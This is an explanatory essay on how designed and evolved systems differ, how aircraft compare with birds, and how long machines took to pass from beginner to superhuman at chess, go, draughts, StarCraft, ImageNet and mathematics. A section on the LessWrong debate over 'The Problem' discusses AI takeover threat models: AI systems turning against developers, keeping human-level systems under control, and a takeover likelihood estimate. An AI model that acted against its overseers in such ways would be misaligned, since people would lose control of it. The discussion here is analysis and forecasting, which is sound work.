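Like evolution, the training of a neural network has no foresight. Its small adjustments follow the local slope, as selection does, and do not favour a change that would help only after several others. Random variation between batches of examples sometimes increases the network's error for a while, much as luck can spread a harmful mutation through a small population, but it does not push the network towards anything in particular.

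Training is nevertheless a much faster search than selection. Each step calculates which way to adjust every one of perhaps hundreds of billions of weights to improve the network. Selection depends only on which organisms left more offspring, and a human generation takes 25 years. Researchers also find that, in practice, large networks seldom get stuck at a bad solution, because with so many weights, some small change to a combination of them will usually help.

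Unlike evolution, designers can add to this local search by choosing a network's architecture, which is the plan of how its parts connect, and they can replace that architecture outright. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It removed the loops that earlier language networks had used to read a sentence word by word. The researchers could drop all the loops at once, without having to make every intermediate network better than the last. No animal lineage could have switched to a brain with a different plan in a single generation.

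Designers can also keep working on a design that performs worse than its rivals because they expect it to surpass them later. In the 1990s and 2000s, neural networks often did worse than other methods, and selection on immediate results would have eliminated them. A few groups kept working on them because they expected larger networks and more data to improve their performance. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, and most of the field soon switched to neural networks.

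Laboratories also have an advantage over evolution because they can restart training and keep the best result. If one training run in 20 produces an unusually good network, a laboratory that makes 50 independent runs has a 92% chance of getting at least one. Evolution also produced many kinds of intelligent animals, but it could not combine their traits. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found in 2016 that the brains of parrots and songbirds contain, on average, about twice as many nerve cells as primate brains of the same mass. Human brains might have benefited from such dense packing, but humans could not inherit it from birds because the two cannot interbreed. A laboratory that finds a better component in someone else's network can copy it the same day, unless its owner keeps it secret.

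When a larger neural network works better, a company can also buy more chips and electricity for it, whereas an ape with a larger brain had to find the extra food in the same forest.

Still, designers are not the ideal engineers in Jacob's comparison. They often cannot tell in advance which architecture will work, and much of their research consists of trying variations and keeping those that score well. They are also constrained by existing hardware. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often succeed because they suit the chips available at the time. Neural networks spread once researchers could run them on graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed for video games. A better kind of network that ran badly on those processors might look like a failure in every early test, and a laboratory would have to design new chips to discover that it was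 better.

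## What aircraft and birds show about designed and evolved systems

Evolution and engineers have both solved the problem of flight, and people have compared flying machines with thinking machines since the early years of AI research. Creative Computing (1977) printed a version of computer scientist Paul Armer's argument that, because people came to understand the natural laws that keep a bird in the air, they may also come to understand how the brain processes information. *Human-level is not the limit* uses airplanes, which are much faster than people, along with skyscrapers and bulldozers, to support the stronger conclusion that machines can also become much better than people at solving problems in general.

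Aircraft far outperform birds in some respects, but more than 120 years after the first powered flight, they still trail birds in others. This matters for the claim that a general intelligence would outperform humans on every cognitive task.

### Copying birds

In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that artificial flight succeeded when engineers stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. Hayes and Ford (1995) use the same comparison in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* to criticize the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. The equivalent for flight would be a flying machine that observers could not tell from a bird. Inventors pursued roughly that goal for centuries. Hayes and Ford think this made sense at first, because nobody knew which features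 of a bird mattered, and copying even the beak was one way to find out. Progress became rapid once inventors aimed for things such as lift and stability and used whatever worked.

The Wright brothers treated engine power, lift and control as separate problems. They tested small model wings in a wind tunnel and, as *The Achievement of Flight* recounts, used kites and gliders to learn how to control an aircraft before adding an engine. On 17 December 1903 they made four powered flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

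The Wright brothers did watch birds, however. They steered by twisting the wings so one side produced more lift than the other, and Smithsonian Magazine (2020) reports that they confirmed the idea by observing vultures. Orville Wright compared learning from a bird to "learning the secret of magic from a magician", because people notice the trick only once they know what to look for. *Brains planes blimps and algorithms* uses the same history to argue that AI resembles the brain the way a plane resembles a bird. Designers still borrow from nature, and *Bio-Inspired Drag Reduction, Power Management, and Energy Harvesting* (2025) reviews features such as the tiny ridges on feathers that reduce drag.

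The Wrights did not copy birds' flapping, which turned out to be much harder for engineers than fixed wings. James DeLaurier of the University of Toronto spent more than 30 years on a piloted aircraft with flapping wings. In July 2006 it flew for 14 seconds and reached a height of about 6 feet, according to *An Ornithopter flies, Davinci's 500-year-old dream realized in Canada* (Wood, 2006). By then, fixed-wing aircraft had been flying for over a century.

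### Matching a mechanism nobody understands

*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Kokotajlo, 2021) uses flight to answer people who think advanced AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient. Suppose a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain would be enough for advanced AI. Evolution would still have produced the brain we have, because the larger one would have needed ten times the energy, and evolution was trying out millions of variations anyway. If the brain would look the same whether AI is easy or hard to build, its complexity is almost no evidence either way.

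In the 1890s, nobody understood how buzzards soared without flapping or how birds kept their balance. A sceptic could have pointed to both gaps, but aircraft turned out not to need soaring, and inventors solved the problem of balance within a few years.

Kokotajlo therefore asks sceptics to show that AI needs a particular ability of the brain, and that researchers will not find a way to produce it soon after their machines reach the brain's scale. He accepts that such a case can sometimes be made, for example about the ability to learn from little data. A machine that learned to run a company much more slowly than a person would make many expensive mistakes, and its skills might be out of date by the time it acquired them. He is not persuaded by this argument, partly because someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case that flying machines needed the energy efficiency of birds.

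Kokotajlo's positive evidence is that engines reached the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle at about the time the Wrights flew, according to historical figures collected by a research assistant. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented. A good engine was not enough, since Samuel Langley's had about four times the power of the Wrights' and weighed only a little more, yet his aircraft crashed into the Potomac nine days before their first flight. But Alberto Santos-Dumont flew a very different aeroplane in Paris in 1906, so without the Wrights the world would probably have waited only a few more years. Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence and would like someone to check whether other inventions with a natural counterpart followed the same pattern.

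If Kokotajlo is right, machines could match people overall fairly soon, but his reasoning counts against the claim that general intelligence implies outperforming humans on every cognitive task. Aircraft arrived when they did because their builders could leave out flapping, soaring and taking off from rough ground. Kokotajlo likewise expects that an AI could transform the world while still being worse than people in some ways.

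The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses flight to argue for slow progress instead. He compares AI research since 1956 to balloons, tethered kites and gliders, which got people into the air long before powered flight. Brooks admits that he chose the analogy to fit beliefs he already held. The history of flight cannot settle his disagreement with Kokotajlo, because they disagree about which point in that history AI has reached.

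### Birds and aircraft, measure by measure

The last column of this table gives the year in which an aeroplane first beat the best performance recorded for a bird.

| Measure | Birds | Aircraft | Aeroplanes ahead since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load carried | About 7 kg (bald eagle) | 254 tonnes (Antonov An-225) | 1903 |
| Speed in level flight | 112 km/h (common swift) | 3,530 km/h (SR-71) | 1911 |
| Speed in a dive | 389 km/h (peregrine falcon) | Slower than the SR-71 flies level | 1923 |
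| Altitude | 11,300 m (Rüppell's vulture) | 25,900 m in level flight (SR-71) | 1927 |
| Distance without landing or refuelling | 13,560 km (bar-tailed godwit) | 41,467 km (GlobalFlyer) | 1946 |
| Time in the air | 10 months (common swift) | 67 days (Zephyr, a solar-powered drone) | Not yet |
| Landing on a branch | Routine | A few experimental drones | Not yet |
| Repair | Heals wounds and regrows feathers | Needs mechanics | Not yet |
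| Reproduction | Lays eggs | Needs factories | Not yet |

Aeroplanes overtook the fastest bird in level flight within eight years of the Wrights' first flight, and their speed record is now more than 30 times the bird's speed. They took 43 years to exceed the nonstop distance of the godwit, which flies from Alaska to Australia without eating. No aeroplane has yet come close to the ten-month flights by swifts that Anders Hedenström and colleagues reported in 2016. The dates of overtaking, a term used earlier for machines and mental tasks, are therefore spread over more than a century.

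Birds may lose some of their remaining advantages over aircraft. In 1995 Hayes and Ford doubted that an airplane would ever land on a tree branch. In 2021 William Roderick, Mark Cutkosky and David Lentink described a small drone that could, using legs modelled on a peregrine falcon's.

Birds are also much more manoeuvrable than piloted aircraft. The biologist Ken Dial explains in the National Wildlife Federation's *The Mystery of Flight* that birds turn much faster than planes partly because they dip an entire wing, while a plane moves only a panel on the wing. According to a 2010 review by Wei Shyy and colleagues, a barn swallow can roll at more than 5,000 degrees a second, compared with about 720 for the A-4 Skyhawk, an agile military jet.

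Even for speed and load, whether aircraft or birds do better depends on the measure. At top speed, the SR-71 covers about 30 times its own length each second, while a swift covers about 180 times its own. The An-225's record load weighed slightly less than the empty aircraft, but an eagle can carry off prey heavier than itself. Kilometres an hour matter for crossing an ocean, but body lengths per second may matter more to a bird chasing insects between trees.

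### The energy cost of flight

Engineers compare the energy needs of vehicles and animals of different sizes by their cost of transport:

cost of transport = power / (weight × speed)

Weight here is a force, measured in newtons, so the units cancel and the result is a plain number. Lower is better. A Boeing 747 weighing 300 tonnes and flying at 250 metres a second burns about 3 kg of fuel a second, which releases roughly 130 million watts. Its weight is about 2.9 million newtons, so its cost of transport is

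130,000,000 / (2,900,000 × 250) ≈ 0.18

A bird's cost of transport is easier to calculate from energy and distance, since power divided by speed is the energy used per metre. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) estimates that a wandering albatross travels 240 metres on a kilojoule of food energy, or 4.2 joules per metre. The bird weighs about 90 newtons, so its cost of transport is 4.2/90, or about 0.05.

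AI Impacts compared two animals and ten machines by how many kilograms, including its own mass, each could move one metre on one joule. This selection of the results adds the cost of transport that each figure implies.

| | Kilogram-metres per joule | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer (1903) | 0.042 | 2.4 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 0.046 |
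| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 0.0009 |

In AI Impacts' first published comparison, which did not include the Zephyr, the albatross was roughly two to eight times as efficient as the 747. In *Flights of wonder*, the study's editor summarized the result as "Evolution mostly won". In 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr, which scored 50 times as high as the albatross, reversing the result on this measure.

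The figures for the Zephyr and the albatross are not really comparable with the 747's, because AI Impacts did not count energy from the sun or wind. In still air, an aircraft's cost of transport cannot be lower than its drag divided by its lift. For the best gliders that ratio is about 1/70, or 0.014, so the Zephyr's 0.0009 must leave out most of the energy it uses. The albatross gets much of its energy from the wind. It can glide about 20 metres for every metre it descends, which gives a ratio of 0.05, and muscles turn only about a quarter of food energy into work. Without help from the wind, its cost of transport would be about 0.2, slightly worse than the 747's.

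A godwit is a fairer comparison because it flaps its wings for the whole flight. Life Itself's *Planes II* compares one with a 747 to examine whether physics requires a certain amount of energy to move each ton a kilometre through the air. Theunis Piersma and Robert Gill found in 1998 that fat made up about 55% of the mass of young godwits leaving Alaska. If a 400-gram godwit burned all its fat over 13,560 km, it would use about 0.63 joules a metre. Dividing that by its average weight on the journey gives a cost of transport of about 0.22, although tailwinds probably help.

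A large airliner uses about as much energy for its weight as an efficient bird does, even though it is 15 times as efficient as the Wright Flyer and airlines have had strong reasons to cut fuel bills. Designers can reduce drag but never remove it, and no engine turns all its fuel into motion. The limit on speed was much higher, and engineers have built aircraft that fly far faster than any animal.

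The comparison changes completely if weight is left out. A monarch butterfly can fly about 350 km on one kilojoule, while a 747 can fly about two millimetres. Distance per kilojoule is not a sensible measure, however, when the task is to carry 400 passengers.

### Kidneys, cameras and computers

One of the most influential forecasts of AI used a comparison of this kind. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated when developers could afford to train an AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. She started with an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, then had to decide how much more computing a human-designed machine would need for the same work.

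One input was an analysis by Paul Christiano, who concluded that artefacts tend to use 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. For example, a dialysis machine averages about 170 watts over a week, while a kidney may use half a watt. He roughly estimated that artificial hearts are 10 to 100 times worse than real ones, and cameras 1,000 to 10,000 times worse than the eye. Solar panels capture sunlight more efficiently than leaves do, but take about 10,000 times as long to capture as much energy as it took to make them.

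But Cotra also considered that engineers can plan ahead and copy what evolution has found, and that an AI would not need every skill that human ancestors needed. She raised the brain's figure only tenfold, to 10^16, and allowed for wide uncertainty. Epoch AI explains that the poor record of artefacts was also one of her reasons for doubting that training an AI would take as little computing as a brain does while growing up.

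Christiano's results range from somewhat better than nature to thousands of times worse, so they give little guidance on where in that range a thinking machine would fall. They also depend on which artefacts he chose and how he measured them. Cotra's median estimate for when such an AI would arrive was about 2050. A March episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) described a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible, although it credited her report with predicting the AI boom. Her tenfold adjustment could still be right, because the date also depended on her forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms.

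A dialysis machine does the kidney's best-known job, filtering the blood, well enough to keep people alive for years, but it does not do everything a kidney does. It does not produce the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, so many patients need injections of it. Doctors have wanted a complete replacement for decades, so this gap is not due to a lack of demand.

### Where minds may differ from wings

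Intelligence has no agreed unit of measurement, whereas flight can be measured in physical units. Ford (2019) expects there to be laws of thought that apply to any reasoner, just as aerodynamics applies to any wing, but researchers have no accepted set of such laws. In *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, Banerjee (2025) uses aircraft to argue that AI need not think like people, but warns that the comparison may mislead because intelligence is more closely tied to goals, values and context than flight is.

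Like intelligence, flying ability has no overall unit, but people can still measure whether a butterfly or a 747 is faster. Many individual mental tasks also have good measures, such as Elo ratings for chess. The claim that machines will outperform people on every task requires a measure for each task, but not a single measure of intelligence.

A second difference is that manufacturers build aircraft for a few purposes. Airlines have not asked for airliners that can perch, so the inability of airliners to do so is little evidence of what engineers could achieve. Boing Boing (2010) recommends a satirical comic in which learned birds define true flight as "powered, feathered locomotion" with flapping wings, and therefore deny that machines can do it. Guzey mocks AI sceptics in a similar way by complaining that planes cannot match a cuckoo chick. The jokes work because travellers do not need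 planes to do these things. But the same examples would be good evidence against a claim that planes are better than birds at everything.

Many AI developers want systems that can do any paid work, so they have more reason than aircraft makers to close the remaining gaps. Software also avoids some of the compromises of aircraft design. The SR-71 cannot hover or turn into a helicopter in flight, whereas a general AI can use a different program for each problem. It may therefore be fairer to compare birds with all flying machines together, including drones. Together, these machines can hover and land on branches, but they still cannot heal or lay eggs.

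Finally, a better AI could help to develop its successor, while a faster plane is of little help to the engineers designing the next one. Machines might then pass people at different mental tasks over a much shorter period than the century in the table. AI systems that do research might also be cheap enough to work on abilities that nobody would pay human engineers to develop. The SR-71's speed record for a piloted jet has stood since 1976, largely because few customers wanted to go faster. Cheap research would help less with tasks where performance is already close to a physical limit or each experiment takes years.

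## How long machines have taken to pass from beginner to superhuman

Aeroplanes took eight years to go from barely flying to outpacing the fastest bird in level flight. AI Impacts has collected dates for similar progress on mental tasks. For each task, its researchers looked for the year a machine first performed like a human beginner and the year one first matched or beat the best people.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
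|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| Draughts | Between 1956 and 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | About 20 |
| Labelling pictures (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The later dates are mostly well documented, but several of the earlier ones are close to guesses.

### How AI Impacts dated each crossing

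AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) defines beginner level as an Elo rating of 800 and the best human level as 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014. The program Rybka 1.2 had a higher rating, 2,902, in 2006. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion nine years earlier, but a six-game match cannot show which player is stronger overall. Using that match as the end point would shorten the crossing from 49 years to 40.

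The evidence for the beginner-level date is much weaker. The date comes from a graph by Hans Moravec, which shows a machine at about 800 in 1957 and gives no source. A 2002 article by Stephen Coles, also without a source, puts a machine above 1,000 in about 1950. AI Impacts chose Moravec's date partly because it gives a shorter time from beginner to superhuman.

If these figures are roughly right, chess programs gained about 43 points a year on their way to the human record. From 2006 to July 2020 the best rating rose from 2,902 to 3,558, or about 47 points a year. Programs thus improved at much the same pace before and after they passed the best human. Their method helps explain this, because it works the same way above the level of a world champion as below it. A chess program of that period searched through possible moves and replies, and looking ahead by one more move by one player multiplied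 the number of positions by about six, even in a well-designed program. With computing power doubling every two years, the program could look one such move further ahead about every five years.

Early go programs rarely played in human tournaments, so they had no ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) instead relied on estimates from the go programmer David Fotland and a go wiki that programs were better than beginners by 1987. Since the first go program dates from 1968, programs took between 30 and 49 years to pass from beginner to superhuman.

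Grace used match results to estimate when machines reached the top human level at Go. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a match of only three games. That October, DeepMind announced a new version that had won 89 of 100 games against the one that beat him, a lead of about 363 Elo points. If results against one opponent carry over to another, the new version was better than Ke Jie as long as the old one could have won more than 11% of its games against him.

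The evidence for draughts is patchier. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, Arthur Samuel of IBM showed his program on television in 1956, and a later history describes it as easily able to beat novices. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as a former Connecticut champion, although he did not win that title until 1966. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games against the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook became champion without winning a match against him, so by 1994 a program had come close to the best player but had not clearly passed him. AI Impacts took most of these dates from Wikipedia, found discrepancies in its accounts, and calls the data somewhat unreliable.

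StarCraft is a real-time war game in which players can't see most of what their opponents are doing. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) puts beginner level in 1998, the year the game came out, because people who write StarCraft-playing programs told him that beating a new player had probably been possible from the start. He did not count the game's built-in computer opponent, since it could see things hidden from the human. At the upper end of the range, DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 in December 2018 against MaNa, a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's standings. The two dates are for different games, because AlphaStar played StarCraft II, which came out in 2010.

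Many players complained that AlphaStar won only because it could give commands faster and more accurately than any human. Korzekwa (2019) mostly agrees in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. So whether a machine had reached professional level by 2018 depends on whether the task is to choose good plans or to win by any means, including fast clicking.

The short crossing in the table comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. A program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each picture belongs to. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses five people as its untrained standard, with a median error rate of 19%. Its trained standard is one person who practised on a few hundred pictures and then had an error rate of 5.1%. The winning neural network of 2012 beat the untrained group, and a network from 2015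 had an error rate of 4.5%.

Someone who practised for years might do much better than that one person. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that used AI Impacts' template, treats the same 5.1% as *average* human performance and dates superhuman performance to 2017, when the error rate had fallen to about half that. About 6% of the labels in ImageNet are wrong, so a difference of 0.6 percentage points between a person and a program means little.

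AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* also lists the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, from photographs of the retina. Programs started only slightly below expert level and took about ten years to reach it. Those ten years cover just the last part of the human range, because an untrained person cannot make the diagnosis.

### How far past people chess programs went

The best chess program of July 2020 was rated 676 points above Carlsen's record. Putting that gap into the Elo formula gives Carlsen an expected score of

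1 / (1 + 10^(676/400)) ≈ 0.02

or two points from 100 games, such as four draws and 96 losses. The calculation treats the two ratings as if they came from one list, which they do not. The program's rating comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates programs mainly on their games against each other, while Carlsen earned his against people. If the lists are out of line by 200 points in one direction or the other, his expected score could be as high as 6% or as low as 0.6%. Programs have also become stronger since 2020.

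### The dispute over "The Problem"

In August 2025, people on the forum LessWrong argued about these crossing times. The argument began with *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), an introduction to AI as an extinction threat. Its six authors, who include Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. *The Problem* said in one passage that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it "vastly outstrips any human's ability" to do it, and that this pattern was almost too common to mention.

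Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that this seemed false for go, chess, mathematics, writing essays, writing code, recognising a dog in a picture and buying things on a website. It would be mostly true of go only if "doing go at all" meant beating one of the top 1,000 professionals, a definition he considered cherry-picked. He also presumed that "very soon" did not mean "typically within 10 years".

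Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI who was not one of the authors, conceded most of this. He called the passage "decidedly hyperbolic" and gave his own estimates: about 40 years for chess, about five for recognising dogs, and about eight for go, if go programs could first really play in 2009. He still defended the passage's underlying point that many people wrongly think skilled humans are close to the best possible performance.

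Harms also offered a defence of the original claim. Suppose a job requires labelling pictures with an error rate below 10%. The 2012 network could not do that job, but a network from 2014 or 2015 could, and it was immediately faster and cheaper than a person and never got tired. Anyone who needed the job done went straight from having to hire a person to preferring a machine.

This is a fair description of what an employer sees, but it makes the claim much weaker. If "able to do the task" means "as good as a skilled person", then the time a machine takes to get from beginner to that level is not counted. The claim then covers only an advantage in speed and price, which a machine can have without giving better answers than people do.

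Harms then proposed a milder claim, that "within just a handful of years" of AI becoming at all competitive with human professionals at a task, people usually can no longer compete. Greenblatt found this reasonable. The claim fits go, where a program first beat a professional in an even game in October 2015 and was ahead of everyone by 2017. It fits chess less well. The program Belle earned the title of master in 1983, 14 years before Deep Blue's match and 23 years before Rybka's rating. Counting instead from 1988, when a grandmaster first lost a tournament game to a computer, the gaps are nine and 18 years.

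The main text of MIRI's *The Problem* is more careful than the disputed passage, because its examples concern only how long machines stay at the level of top professionals. One example is predicting protein shapes, which people could never do well unaided, so there is hardly a range of human skill for a machine to cross. Another is AlphaGo Zero, which began with no knowledge of go and was far better than any person within three days.

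The three days that AlphaGo Zero spent in training are compatible with Grace's figure of more than 30 years, which is how long people took to invent a system that could learn like that. Both figures are relevant to a laboratory. The longer one suggests that the field as a whole gets years of warning, but the shorter one means that a particular system could pass through the entire human range between one test and the next.

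### Why the length of the gap matters

Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, thought the milder wording made a substantive difference. He argued that if AI roughly matched people at software engineering, research and computer security for several years before far better AI arrived, everyone would by then be able to see that AI is very important. Researchers could also study the human-level systems to find out whether and when they turn against their developers, and could use them to work on safety or to guard against stronger systems. The human-level systems would bring risks of their own, but he thinks people could probably keep them under control. He estimates that three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

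*How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a question posted on an effective altruism forum, makes the same point in terms of the range of human cognitive ability. The width of that range determines how long people have between AI useful enough to change the economy and AI capable enough to threaten their survival.

Yudkowsky denied that a longer gap solves the main problem, which he compared to raising a dragon in a city. Whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, at some point it first becomes strong enough to burn the city, and its keepers know only what they learned when it was weaker. Shlegeris answered that conclusions from one situation often hold in another, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He thought the argument had to show why AI systems in particular would behave differently once they were strong enough to take over.

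So the two sides disagree less about the length of the gap than about what people could learn during it. But Shlegeris is right that an argument that leaves out the gap is missing a step, because many of the people it is meant to persuade think those years would make the situation manageable.

### The village idiot and Einstein

The expectation that machines will cross the human range quickly is older than most of this evidence. Yudkowsky argued for it in *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. He wrote that in everyday life, the scale of intelligence seems to run from a village idiot to Einstein. His diagram instead places the two close together, with a chimpanzee and a mouse some way to their left and a lot of room to their right. He reasoned that the two human brains have the same parts and differ only in small adjustments, while the design of a chimpanzee's brain is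 much further from either. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

Scott Alexander described what this idea would mean for AI in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), on his blog Slate Star Codex. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach that of an average person on 1 January 2040 and that of Einstein the next day. Alexander found this very convincing until he saw how long chess programs had taken to go from beginner to superhuman.

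Two AI Impacts articles address the argument that because human brains are so similar, machines should cross the range of human ability quickly. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects this inference, and *The range of human intelligence* explains what is wrong with it. Runners also have bodies of nearly identical design, but the fastest can run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Much of the variation between people may come from harmful mutations, which arise in every generation before selection can remove them. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but this does not show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. In the extreme case, a dead brain has almost the same structure as a living one, but nobody concludes that it would be easy to revive.

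Small differences between brains are therefore weak evidence of how much work it takes to improve a machine. Direct measures of performance suggest that the human range is wide. William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. AI Impacts does not know how common such differences are, or how much they come from practice rather than general ability.

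One of several explanations Alexander considered for the slow crossings is that brains are badly suited to chess. He imagined a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it can run only Minecraft. She builds a calculator out of blocks inside the game, and it is extremely slow however fast the computer is. If people play chess in a similarly roundabout way, a bad player may perform almost as badly as possible, and a good one may simply have found a way to use more of the brain's power. This theory predicts narrow ranges of human ability on tasks for which brains evolved. The three-year crossing in image recognition fits it, but Alexander pointed out that driving also relies on sight and movement, and self-driving cars in 2017 seemed stuck between bad and good drivers.

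The explanation he found most satisfactory, though shocking, is that people are so far ahead of other animals that even the differences between people are large. On an invented scale where a mouse scores 10 and a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot might score 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Starting from zero, a project that gained four points a year would match the chimpanzee in five years and Einstein 45 years after that. It would spend more than 37 of those 45 years within the human range.

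Measurements do not settle whether steps in intelligence should be compared as ratios or as differences. The encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what is typical for its body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that anyone who describes intelligence as growing exponentially is already assuming that minds can be placed in a single order.

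Scott Alexander argued on Slate Star Codex that if the range of human intelligence is wide, machines making steady progress will take a long time to cross it. But if evolution covered such a distance in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to increase once a mind has the right basic design, which would make fast progress more likely. Alexander compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but can be made larger by adding more hydrogen.

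Crossing times are measured in years of work, so they don't depend on a choice of scale, and the pattern differs between tasks. In chess, programs spent almost no time below beginner level and about 49 years within the human range, much as Hofstadter's objection would suggest. In image recognition, they spent at least 14 years below the level of an untrained person and then crossed the human range in three, which looks more like Yudkowsky's diagram. The difference may come from how the programs worked. Programmers could write the rules of chess into a program from the start, so even the first complete program played like a beginner. Nobody could write down rules for recognising a dog, and networks that learn had to become quite powerful before they could compete with even an untrained person.

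### General systems

Most of these cases involve narrow systems. General systems have crossed parts of the human range much faster, especially in mathematics. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a benchmark of problems from school competitions. The language models they tested solved between 3% and 7% of the problems. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Google's model Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% on a sample of the problems in September 2024. Models took a little over two years to go from the student's level to the medallist's.

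In 2024 Google DeepMind's specialised systems came within a point of a gold medal on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In July 2025 general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Five of the school pupils competing solved all six, so the best people were still ahead.

In 2026, AI went on to solve open research problems. Putera reports that Jared Lichtman, an expert on one of them, said GPT-5.4 Pro's solution was from "The Book", the imaginary volume in which, according to Paul Erdős, God keeps the most beautiful proofs. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months,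 compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

General systems took about four and a half years, from June 2022 to November 2026, to go from proving theorems at the level of a reluctant student to proving results that no mathematician had been able to prove. Mathematics also includes inventing concepts and choosing which questions to ask, and some famous problems, such as P versus NP, are still open. The starting point is also debatable, because in 1956 a program called Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work on logic. Counting from then, machines took 70 years, but that figure covers the whole effort to make machines do mathematics, not just language models.

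Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the visual puzzles on which o3 did well at great expense. Its small interactive environments come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

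In eight months, machines therefore went from scoring almost nothing to either a perfect score or well short of one, depending on the setup. As with AlphaStar's clicking, the result depends on what counts as part of the task. A person playing an unfamiliar game gets no adapted setup, and without one the models had not yet caught up. Because people can solve all the environments, even a score of 100% shows only that a machine has matched them.

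Progress on ordinary work looks less abrupt. HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) describes MIT research by Matthias Mertens, Neil Thompson and their colleagues, who examined thousands of real tasks across the American economy. They found that AI's abilities rose steadily rather than in surges, so workers and governments should generally be able to see the advances coming. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI could surpass almost all people at almost everything shortly after 2027.

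A smooth rise can still be fast, so this finding alone does not refute Amodei's date. An average over thousands of tasks can also rise smoothly while individual tasks change suddenly, as Barak argued about jobs made up of many skills. The finding counts most strongly against the idea that machines will pass people at all kinds of work at the same time.

Recent crossings may be shorter partly because computing power grows faster than it used to. If computing power doubled every two years during the 49 years that chess programs took to cross the human range, the crossing took about 24 doublings. If a developer now increases the computing power behind a system fourfold each year, or two doublings a year, the same 24 doublings would take 12 years. The comparison is rough, because much of the progress in chess came from better programs, and other tasks may need more doublings or fewer. But it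 shows how the time needed to cross the human range could shrink even if the range stays equally wide.

### Tasks without a crossing time

The table gives crossing times only for tasks that machines have mastered, because a task they have not mastered has no end date. Suppose machines reached beginner level at ten tasks in 1980, and five crossings take 20 years while the other five take 80. In 2026, the completed crossings would average 20 years, although the true average for all ten is 50.

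Handling objects is a likely example of a slow crossing. AI Impacts quotes an estimate by the roboticist Aaron Dollar that in 20 years, robotic grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* likewise rates dexterity as below that of people except on specific tasks. (Which mental tasks general systems still do worse than people is a separate question.)

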